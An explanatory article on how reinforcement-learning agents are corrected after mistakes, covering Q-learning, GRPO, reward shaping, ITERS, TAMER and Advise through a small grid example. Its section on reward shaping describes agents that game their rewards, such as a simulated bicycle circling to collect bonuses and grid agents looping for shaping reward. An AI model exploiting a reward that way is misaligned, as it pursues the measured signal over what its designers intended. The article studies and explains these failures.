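# Corrective feedback in reinforcement learning: signals that teach an agent not to repeat its mistakes

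## What a mistake is to a learning agent, and how a correction reaches it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games, control robots and write code. The agent usually starts with little or no knowledge of its task, so it makes mistakes, often the same one many times. Corrective feedback is a signal given in response to a detected mistake and intended to make the agent less likely to repeat it. The signal can range from a negative number to a paragraph of explanation.

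A mistake is always defined by some detector, such as a person watching the agent or a written rule. The learning algorithm has no separate category for mistakes. It works with higher and lower numbers, so a correction has a lasting effect only if it changes the numbers that determine what the agent does next.

### A grid with one bad square

Picture six squares in two rows:

```
B   C   D
A   H   G
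```

The agent starts at A and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal, G, earns 10 and ends the attempt. Entering the hazard, H, earns -10 and also ends the attempt. Every other move earns 0. The layout is a cut-down version of the cliff-walking exercise that Sutton and Barto (2018) use to compare learning methods in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

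The *state* is the square the agent stands on, the *action* is its move, and the *reward* is the number it receives after the move. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Each extra move before a reward multiplies its worth by the *discount*, written γ, which is 0.9 in this example. The safe route (up, right, right, down) earns 0, 0, 0 and 10, so from A it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The rest of the route is worth 8.1 from B, 9 from C and 10 from D.

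The choice of γ affects how the agent values its moves. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar corridor of squares. With γ = 0, only the move that reaches the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every move has the same value, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, often a set of probabilities. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the state's value, or how much better the action is than what the policy does on average.

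If an agent goes right half the time and down half the time at C, and makes no errors elsewhere, the Q-value of "right" at C is 9 and the Q-value of "down" is −10. The value of C is their average, −0.5, so "right" has an advantage of +9.5 and "down" has an advantage of −9.5.

### Learning from a fall

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the Q-value for every pair of state and action, and adjusts one of them after each move:

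new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent steps down from C. The reward is −10 and nothing follows, so the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. A second fall would bring it to −7.5, a third to −8.75, and so on towards −10. But after the first fall, the estimates for the other three moves at C are still 0 or higher, so an agent that always picks the move with the highest estimate will never step down from C again.

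That agent learns from one punishment because its table is small and its choices always follow the table. Useful agents are harder to correct, mostly because of the ways they differ from it.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better route, so designers usually make it act at random some of the time. In a textbook exercise called cliff walking, the agent does so on one move in ten. Each ordinary move earns a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff earns −100. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the cliff's edge, but keeps falling off because of the random moves. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, updates its estimates using the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random. It learns a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward during training.

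In the six-square grid, an agent with perfect Q-values and the same rate of random moves would still step down from C on 2.5% of its visits there, because it moves at random one time in ten and one in four of those moves is down. More punishment would not lower that rate, since the estimates are already correct. Less exploration would lower it, and so would having someone block the move before the agent makes it.

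Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, without the table. After a rollout, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with a baseline. It makes the action more probable in that state if the return beat the baseline and less probable if it fell short, and the size of the gap sets the size of the change. Murphy describes the usual baseline, the estimated value of the state, which makes the gap an estimate of the advantage. For the agent that picks "down" half the time at C, a fall returns −10 against a baseline of −0.5, so the algorithm lowers the probability of "down" with a weight of 9.5.

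The agent gets this push only when it falls. If it steps down from C on one visit in a hundred, it gets one correction about H per hundred visits. Corrections therefore become rarer as the agent gets better at avoiding the hazard.

### GRPO: grading on a curve

Estimating the baseline usually takes a second neural network. For a large language model, where each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), this is expensive. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek dropped the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced *group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version for tasks where a program can check the answer, with a score R of 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

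advantage of a rollout = (its R − the group's mean R) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose eight rollouts all go from A to B to C, where two go right and reach the goal and six go down into H. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fall gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the actions in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable. It also limits how far one update can move the policy, and penalises drift from a reference model.

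GRPO compares each rollout's score with the mean of its group. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why practitioners often run it with far more samples per prompt than older methods. It also means that the agent learns nothing from a mistake the whole group makes. If all eight rollouts fall into H, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

A harsher penalty also changes nothing in this example. If a fall scores −10 or −1,000 instead of 0, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. This holds when there are only two possible scores. With three or more, the size of a penalty does alter their relative advantages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler form that subtracts the group average without dividing, and the size of the penalty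 would affect the advantages there.

### Why the same mistake comes back

Sometimes the reward function doesn't penalize a mistake. If the designer of the grid forgets about H, the agent can walk through it without a penalty. The route through H takes two moves and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 7.29 for the safe route. The agent will learn to cross the hazard every time, because doing so is optimal under the reward it was given.

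A small penalty does not fix this. With a penalty of 1 for crossing H, the shortcut is still worth 8, more than the safe route. A reward-maximising agent takes whichever route is worth more after the penalty is subtracted, so the penalty has to exceed 1.71 before the agent prefers the safe route.

In other cases the punishment comes too late for the agent to tell which action was at fault. This is the *credit assignment* problem. Pignatelli (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in most real decision problems, feedback is noisy and delayed and carries little information about causes.

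Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 10 two moves after entering H. If it goes from A into H, up to C and right to D, it receives the penalty on the move from C to D. Q-learning then lowers its estimate for going right at C, even though the safe route requires that move.

More experience helps, but slowly. In Murphy's corridor, with a reward of 1 at the end and a step size of 1, the first rollout gives value only to the final move. The second rollout gives the move before it 0.9, and the third gives the one before that 0.81, so value spreads back one square per rollout. Sutton and Barto show that looking more steps ahead speeds this up. After a single success, a ten-step method credits the last ten actions, while a one-step method credits only the last. In the poison case, though, the state would also have to record that the agent had swallowed the poison. Otherwise a poisoned agent at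 C and a healthy one at C share the same table entry, and the algorithm mixes their outcomes in it.

GRPO assigns credit more crudely because, in the form above, it gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. All eight rollouts began by going up from A, which was correct. GRPO gives that move an advantage of -0.58 in each of the six rollouts that fell and +1.73 in each of the two that succeeded. These cancel (apart from an adjustment for rollout length in the original formula), so the net penalty falls on the mistaken choice at C. This works because the eight rollouts differ in only one move. Two attempts by a language model at a long coding task may differ in thousands of tokens, too many for a handful of rollouts to isolate the mistake.

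The remaining cause is that the agent learned the correction and then lost it. In a table, the −5 for stepping down from C doesn't change until the next fall. Most modern agents replace the table with a neural network, which uses the same weights to estimate values for every square, so training on B and D can shift the estimate for C. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) defines *catastrophic forgetting* as new experience overwriting previous experience.

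Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this forgetting. *Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) explains that an agent's successive experiences are very similar, so a network can predict well by constantly adjusting to its immediate surroundings while forgetting everything else. Successfully avoiding H makes this worse, because the agent stops producing data about H.

*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and suggests forgetting as the reason. To address this, the researchers saved the starting points of episodes that had ended badly and started some later episodes from them. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. Forgetting may not have been the main problem, or the extra caution may have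 lost as much reward as it gained, and the experiment doesn't show which. *Trial without Error* (2017) has firmer evidence, from the game Pong.

The standard defence is *experience replay*. The agent stores its past moves with their outcomes and keeps retraining on random samples of them, so a fall from long ago can keep lowering the estimate for "down". Murphy notes that replay needs a method that can learn from actions an older policy chose. Q-learning is one such method, whereas plain policy-gradient methods learn from fresh rollouts. Rolnick and colleagues combined learning from replay with learning from fresh rollouts in a method called CLEAR, which greatly reduced forgetting in agents that had to learn several tasks.

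### What notices the mistake, and what the agent gets

Systems that correct an agent differ in what detects the mistake and in what the agent receives afterwards. The two choices are largely independent. A person can press a key for "bad" or grab the controls, and a rule can subtract 10 from the reward or print a sentence.

A person can recognise mistakes that nobody listed in advance, but people are slow and get tired. A classifier trained on past mistakes can run continuously, though it can go wrong in situations unlike its training data. A fixed rule ("never enter H") is exact and easy to apply, but it covers only what its author thought of. Tests and error messages are often already part of the environment, but they catch only mistakes that cause a visible failure.

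"Corrective feedback" also has another meaning in this literature. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, use it for a process with no outside detector, in which an agent overestimates an action, tries it as a result, sees the real reward, and lowers its estimate. They show that this self-correction works in one-step tasks but can fail in Q-learning, where each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. If the estimates at C are wrong, visiting B over and over won't fix the estimates at B. Their algorithm gives more weight to the stored experience most likely to reduce such errors. This problem concerns how an agent learns from its own data and is separate from corrections that come from a person, a classifier, a rule or an error message.

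Sutton and Barto distinguish evaluative feedback, which indicates how good an action was but not whether a better one existed, from instructive feedback, which names the correct action regardless of what the agent did. If the agent steps down from C, the evaluation "bad" leaves three other moves open, while the instruction "go right" leaves one. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) express this difference in bits: a yes-or-no verdict carries one bit, and naming one of n actions carries log₂ n bits, which is two in this grid.

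The forms that matter for correction are these:

| Form | In the grid, when the agent steps down from C | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | An extra −10 | The reward |
| Rating | A person presses "bad" | The reward, or the policy update in place of the advantage |
| Direction | "Not so far down" (for an agent that also chooses a distance) | The policy |
| Replacement action | An overseer moves the agent right instead | The action itself, then the policy or value estimate if the algorithm trains on it |
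| Text | "There is a pit below C. Go right." | The policy, if the agent is a model that can read |

The right-hand column reflects custom. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) turned six forms of feedback, including ratings, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions, into learned reward functions. Descriptions generally did best across ten environments, but demonstrations did best in a simulated swimming task. The feedback was simulated, however, and the researchers kept a correction only if it scored higher than the behaviour it replaced, whereas a person's correction may not be an improvement.

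Bignold and colleagues compared two kinds of advice in a study of only twenty students. The task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Ten students approved or disapproved of the agent's last move; approval added 1 to its reward and disapproval subtracted 1. The other ten told the agent to go left or right, which it then did. This second group gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and their advice was more accurate.

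This is encouraging for replacement actions, but the researchers had explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand, and in a harder task the adviser may not know the right move. The statistics are also weak. For the questionnaire results, the researchers used a significance threshold of p = 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one result they call significant.

Where a correction enters the learning process determines how it can fail. A penalty in the reward passes through all the mechanisms described above, so the agent can discount it, attribute it to the wrong move, outweigh it with a larger reward or forget it. The penalty can also change which policy is best, unless the designer uses potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. Sutton and Barto advise against using the reward to tell an agent how to do its task, and suggest using the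 initial policy or the initial value estimates instead. In the grid, that could mean setting the Q-value of "down" at C to −10 before training starts. A correction to the policy changes the probability of the action directly, so it doesn't have to outweigh a competing reward.

Replacing the action is the only option that prevents the fall as it happens. What the agent learns from the replacement depends on which action the algorithm records. Suppose the agent chooses "down" at C, an overseer substitutes "right", and the agent lands safely on D with a reward of 0. If the algorithm records the move as "right", the estimate for "down" does not change, and the agent may choose it again when the overseer isn't watching. Recording it as "down" is worse, because the update pulls the estimate for "down" towards 0.9 × 10 = 9, the value of the correct move, and so teaches the agent to step towards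 the hazard. To teach the agent to avoid "down", the designer has to penalize the blocked move or train the policy directly on the overseer's choice.

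## Ordinary reward shaping: the bicycle that rode in circles

The simplest way to correct an agent is to change its reward. *Reward shaping* adds extra reward to the task's reward to speed up or steer learning. One of its best-known failures involves a simulated bicycle.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a version of Sarsa to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. An agent that has to find such a goal by chance may take a very long time to get its first reward, so in their first experiments they also rewarded it for driving towards the goal. They did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

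The bicycle agent had found the behaviour that earned the most under the reward it was given, as had the agent in the grid whose designer forgot about the hazard.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, the agent can always increase its total reward by repeating this loop once more before reaching the goal.

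Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced this problem in a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. The agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it learned to go round in a loop and keep collecting the bonus.

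### Extra rewards that cancel out

In Klassen's row of positions, the repair is to take 3 away for every step back. A loop then costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward:

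F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that this form of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. The proof is short. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its extra return, with later rewards discounted as usual, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. After T moves, the extra return is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. As Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, since a policy whose return was 1 below the best is still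 1 below it after shaping.

Without the γ in the formula, an agent can again collect reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did. Suppose a designer leaves it out and gives one square a potential of 10 and every other square 0. The agent gains 10 for entering the square and loses 10 for leaving it one move later. If the task discounts rewards with γ = 0.9, that loss is worth only 9 at the time of entry, so each visit brings a net gain of 1.

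Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer assumes nothing about how the environment behaves, any other extra reward on transitions, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) later strengthened this result. The result doesn't imply that every other bonus does harm, and a designer who knows more about the task has more freedom. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a method that adds bonuses of any kind but subtracts them all before the end, which also preserves the best policies.

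The theorem guarantees only that shaping is safe. For shaping to help, the designer needs a good potential, and Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the six-square grid from the previous section, B gets 8.1, C gets 9, and the two squares where an attempt ends get 0. Every move along the safe route then earns 0 in total. Going back from C to B earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71, and stepping down from C into the hazard earns −10 − 9 = −19. These totals are the advantages of the moves under the best policy. The agent learns that going back was a mistake as soon as it makes the move, before it sees how much later it reaches the goal.

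Nobody who needs to train an agent has those values, of course. Designers use rough estimates, such as the distance left to the goal.

### What happens to a penalty

Suppose a designer wants to use a potential to punish a mistake. In the version of the grid where the designer forgot about the hazard H, the agent can walk through H without a penalty. The designer notices the error and sets Φ to −10 on H and 0 everywhere else.

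Entering H now brings a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving it one move later brings a reward of 10, which is worth 9 at the moment of entry, so the net penalty is zero. Waiting on H doesn't change this, because each extra move there brings a reward of 1, which exactly makes up for the delay in the reward for leaving.

| What the designer adds | Value of the shortcut through H | Value of the safe route |
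|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 7.29 |
| Potential of −10 on H | 9 | 7.29 |
| Plain penalty of 10 for entering H | −1 | 7.29 |

The potential does affect the agent early on. Consider a Q-learning agent with a step size of 0.5 and all its estimates at 0. The first time it moves from A to H and on to G, its estimate for entering H drops to −4.5, so it starts to prefer other moves. But it also begins to learn that moving from H to G gives a reward of 20, which is 10 for reaching the goal plus the 10 that the potential gives back on leaving H. If random exploration takes it along the same route twice more, the estimate for entering H rises to −2.25 and then to 1.125, on its way to 9. The agent eventually learns to go through the hazard, just as it would have without the potential.

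A plain penalty of 10 works here because it isn't potential-based. It changes which policy is best, and the designer wants that change if the task's reward ignores the mistake.

The same property is harmful when the detector is wrong. In the original grid, where entering H carries a penalty of 10 and ends the attempt, a faulty detector might flag the harmless square C. The safe route enters C on its second move, so a plain penalty of 10 there is discounted to 9 at the start and lowers the route's value from 7.29 to −1.71. The only other way to G is through H, so the agent does best by bumping into the outer wall forever, for a return of 0. If C had a potential of −10 instead, the agent would avoid the square for a while, then learn that the warning was false and take the safe route.

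Potential-based shaping is therefore a good way to deliver warnings about mistakes that the task's reward already punishes. The agent hears about the danger sooner, and a false alarm wears off. If the task's reward doesn't punish the mistake, a true alarm wears off as well. A designer in that position has to use a penalty that lasts, and accept that it also lasts when the detector errs. (The researchers who devised intrinsic fear, a learned penalty for nearing past disasters, proved a bound on how much such a penalty can cost.)

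### If the attempt ends on the hazard

This all assumes that the agent leaves H, which cancels the penalty for entering it. In the original grid the agent can't leave, because H ends the attempt. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) then doesn't shrink to zero, and a potential of −10 on H becomes a lasting penalty of 9. The same happens if a time limit stops the attempt while the agent is on H.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) examines this case. The usual remedy is to give every terminal state a potential of 0. If the designer forgets, the agent can settle on a different policy than it would without shaping. This may do no harm if a hazard has a negative potential, since the designer wanted the agent to avoid it. A positive potential is more dangerous. If Φ measures closeness to the goal G, the hazard H gets a high potential because it is next to G, and an agent that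 falls in keeps the bonus.

But setting Φ(H) to 0 removes the extra penalty for the fall. For a mistake that ends the attempt, the designer must choose between the theorem's guarantee and an extra penalty on the mistake itself. The designer can still lower the potential on nearby squares, so that the agent gets a warning as it approaches. Bahrpeyma adds that if a program learns the potential during training, the designer has to set the zero explicitly, because training does not guarantee it.

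### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (a note first published in 2003), explains why an extra reward on every move can have so little lasting effect. For Q-learning with a table, shaping with Φ is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-value of every action in state s and leaving the rewards unchanged.

To see this, take two agents. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but each of its Q-values starts out higher by Φ(s). After a move with task reward r, the shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to this error:

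r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × best Q(s′) − Q(s, a)

Rearranging the terms gives

r + γ × [best Q(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The square brackets hold the second agent's estimates, so this is also the second agent's error. If the two tables differ by Φ before a move, they still differ by Φ after it, and so on throughout training. Φ(s) raises or lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state equally, so the two agents also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. This includes agents that pick the action with the highest estimate, with or without some random moves. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and similar methods.

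A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience later overwrites. Wiewiora suggests that designers who use a table of values should use these guesses as the table's starting values and skip the shaping. When the states are continuous, there is no table to fill in, and shaping may still be useful.

The equivalence also implies that a negative potential, the natural choice for marking mistakes, can slow learning, because it has the same effect as low initial Q-values. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when these values are too low, the time an agent takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas the growth is only polynomial when they are too high and the environment is deterministic. The Q-learning agent in the grid needed random moves to discover that H was passable. Without them, it might never have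 tried the shortcut again, even though taking it was still the best policy.

The equivalence is looser with neural networks. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding the same constant to every potential measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it should make no difference. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the shift may still change how the network learns it.

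### Advice about actions

A potential on states can't single out one bad move. Setting Φ to −10 on H affects the estimates for all the moves at H, but the estimate for stepping down from C doesn't change until the agent has tried it. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore extended the method to potentials on pairs of state and action, which they called advice:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

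The same cancellation leaves each Q-value lower by Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) differs from action to action, the agent has to add it back whenever it chooses a move. Suppose the advice for "down" at C is −10 and all other advice is 0. An untrained agent whose estimates are all 0 then scores "down" at −10 and everything else at 0, so it avoids a fall it has never experienced. If the adviser mistakenly puts the −10 on "right", the shaping rewards gradually push the learned estimate for "right" up to 19, and adding −10 gives the correct value of 9.

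An agent that doesn't add the advice back overestimates the value of stepping down from C, the move that the adviser warned against. The true value is −10, but the agent's learned estimate settles at 0.

Advice is also awkward to express as potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the extra reward (ignoring discounting) is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action gets no encouragement. Someone correcting an agent would rather subtract 1 from the reward whenever it takes the unwanted action.

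Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert write any reward function and had the program work out the potential. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second value function from the negative of the expert's reward and uses its current estimates as the potential, Φ. Once the agent has learned this function, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. The method builds on a proof by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) that a potential may change during training, as long as each shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that if Φ starts at 0, the best policy doesn't change and the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions.

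The new method looked good in experiments. In the 20-by-20 grid, it learned much faster than an agent without advice, using the same bonus for moving right or down that had trapped an agent that received it directly. It also did best in cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The plain bonus did less harm there than in the grid, because the aim is to keep going for as long as possible and a loop can help.

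However, the conclusion about the best policy was wrong. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. When the shaping rewards are summed from any moment onwards, the term that remains is the potential at that moment, not the potential at the start of training. Starting Φ at 0 therefore removes the bias only for the first move. A simpler reason to doubt the conclusion is that if the shaping reward ends up equal to the expert's reward on average, the agent has much the same incentives as if the designer had added the expert's reward directly, and adding a reward directly is what led the bicycle to ride in circles.

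Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, so the problem went unnoticed. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2-by-2 grid in which a bad expert gave the agent a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even when they raised the initial rate of random moves from 10% to 50%. When they corrected the method by adding the current Φ back at each choice, the agent did find the best route, but good advice then made it learn more slowly than no advice. According to them, Φ keeps getting more negative as the agent learns, so adding it at each choice takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards had given.

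Their remedy, *policy invariant explicit shaping* or PIES, doesn't change the task's reward. The agent learns one set of Q-values from that reward and another from the advice, then chooses the action with the best weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice falls steadily from 1 to 0, so in the end only the task's reward counts and bad advice can't do permanent damage. In the small grid, the agent found the best route despite the bad expert. In the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, good advice made it learn faster than plain Sarsa.

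This comparison somewhat favors PIES, because Behboudian and colleagues tuned the speed of the fade to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the best setting phased out bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50. Someone using the method on a new task wouldn't know whether their advice was good or bad. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that on a fixed schedule, the agent can waste effort on bad advice and get too little out of good advice. PIES also has the same limitation as a potential when the task's reward doesn't penalize a mistake, because the warning has no effect once the weight reaches 0.

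### Repairing a wrong reward

All of these methods treat the task's reward as correct and protect it from the adviser. ITERS, which Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, instead assumes that the reward is wrong and that a person can see that the resulting behaviour is wrong. The person's correction is meant to change which policy is best.

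After every 10,000 or 20,000 training steps, the user inspects the ten rollouts that score highest under the current reward. This is a sensible choice because mistakes that earn a high reward will appear there, although the user may miss mistakes that occur only in low-scoring rollouts. The user marks the start and end of any stretch of bad behaviour and explains the objection by pointing to a feature of the state (such as the car's position across the road), pointing to the actions, or writing a simple rule.

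The program uses the explanation to turn one marked stretch into 10,000 variants, keeping the part that the user objected to and randomising everything else. A neural network then learns to predict how many times the user has marked behaviour of this kind. In the next round of training, the agent receives a penalty equal to that prediction times a strength setting, λ. If the behaviour persists, the user marks it again and the penalty grows, so nobody has to work out the right penalty in advance.

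Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a flaw in the reward:

| Task | What the reward left out | What the simulated user marked | Average marks needed | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | Any cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 | 0.1 |
| Highway driving | Any cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 | 2 |
| Stock management | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 | 0.5 |

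In the grid, each step forward reduced the reward by 1 and reaching the goal added only 1, so the agent had learned to turn on the spot instead of moving forward. With the best λ in each task, the agent trained with ITERS did as well as one trained on the correct reward. For highway driving, this comparison uses lane changes, because the two agents' overall scores were too close to tell apart. That task also needed far more marks than the others, since a car can change lanes too often in many different situations.

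The results depend heavily on λ, whose best value varied by a factor of 20 between tasks. On the highway, settings of 0.5 and 1 were too weak to correct the driving within 50 rounds. In the grid, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, and Gajcin and colleagues suspect that the stronger penalty also discouraged good moves. They could pick the best setting because they had the correct reward to compare against, which a real user of ITERS would not have. They ran each setting only three times. They did not compare ITERS with any other method, arguing that earlier methods assumed feedback that agrees with the task's reward.

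The larger weakness is that no people took part. A program marked mistakes by following the rules in the table, and it never missed one or marked inconsistently. A designer who can write such a rule could subtract a penalty directly and wouldn't need ITERS. The experiments do show that a network can recover a simple rule from a few marked examples and that the resulting penalty can overcome a faulty reward. Gajcin and colleagues left a study with human users for future work.

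## People who correct an agent as it acts: TAMER and the two COACH methods

ITERS collects corrections only after the agent has finished its rollouts, but a person can also watch the agent live and respond to each move. The simplest response is a rating, with one key for "good" and another for "bad".

If the ratings are added to the reward, the agent may go round in circles to collect praise, as the bicycle did. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers often saw such loops when they treated human ratings as reward.

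### Predicting the trainer's verdict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid the loops by never adding up the ratings. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the rating the trainer would give each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without using the task's own reward. It ignores ratings that may come later, because a trainer who presses "bad" has already considered where the move leads.

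With a table of predictions, the update after each rating would be

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (rating − old prediction)

This is the Q-learning update without the term for the next state. Suppose all predictions in the six-square grid start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the trainer presses "bad" (−1) when the agent steps down from C into the hazard. The prediction for "down" drops to −0.5 while the other moves stay at 0, so the agent tries another move next time. Knox and Stone found that the agent explored enough this way without any random moves, since each "bad" pushes it towards a different action. The agent would not explore enough if the trainer didn't know that a better action existed.

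If the trainer gives no rating, TAMER changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. In Mountain Car, one of the two test tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had made further moves by the time anyone could press a key to rate one. TAMER therefore spread each rating over the moves made 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents for Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group could not program. The trainers had practised on two earlier agents. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. A competing program that learned without a trainer cleared 5 in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The best program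 without a trainer learned nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game.

The result in Mountain Car was similar but less pronounced. The agents with trainers did better over the first five attempts, and then a well-tuned Sarsa agent caught up. A TAMER agent's trainer helps it improve quickly at first, but the agent has no other way to learn which moves are good.

### A rating as evidence

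Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), keep the task's reward and combine it with the ratings in a different way. Their algorithm, Advise, treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. It assumes that the trainer knows the best action, and that each label reaches the agent correctly with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a best action is

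C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives an action a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94, and one label of each kind gives 0.5. If only one action can be best, a label on one action also affects the others. A single "wrong" for stepping down from cell C in the grid lowers the probability of that move from 1/4 to 1/13 and raises each of the other three to 4/13. A second "wrong" lowers it to 1/49.

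The agent gets another set of probabilities from its own experience with the task's reward. Advise multiplies the two sets and rescales the products to sum to 1. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to convert a "wrong" into an amount of reward. When Griffith and colleagues instead added the ratings to the reward, they tried sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The best size was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in a small version of Frogger.

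Each method's score was its total reward over 300 attempts, relative to the same learner without feedback and as a fraction of the maximum. When a simulated teacher labelled every move correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the ratings to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. The scores were closer when the labels were rarer or less reliable. In one such Pac-Man test, adding the ratings to the reward did worse than no feedback, while Advise did about as well as no feedback.

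The comparison favors Advise in one respect, because Advise had an estimate of the simulated teacher's reliability, C. With a real trainer, someone has to guess C. The simulated teacher also responded without delay.

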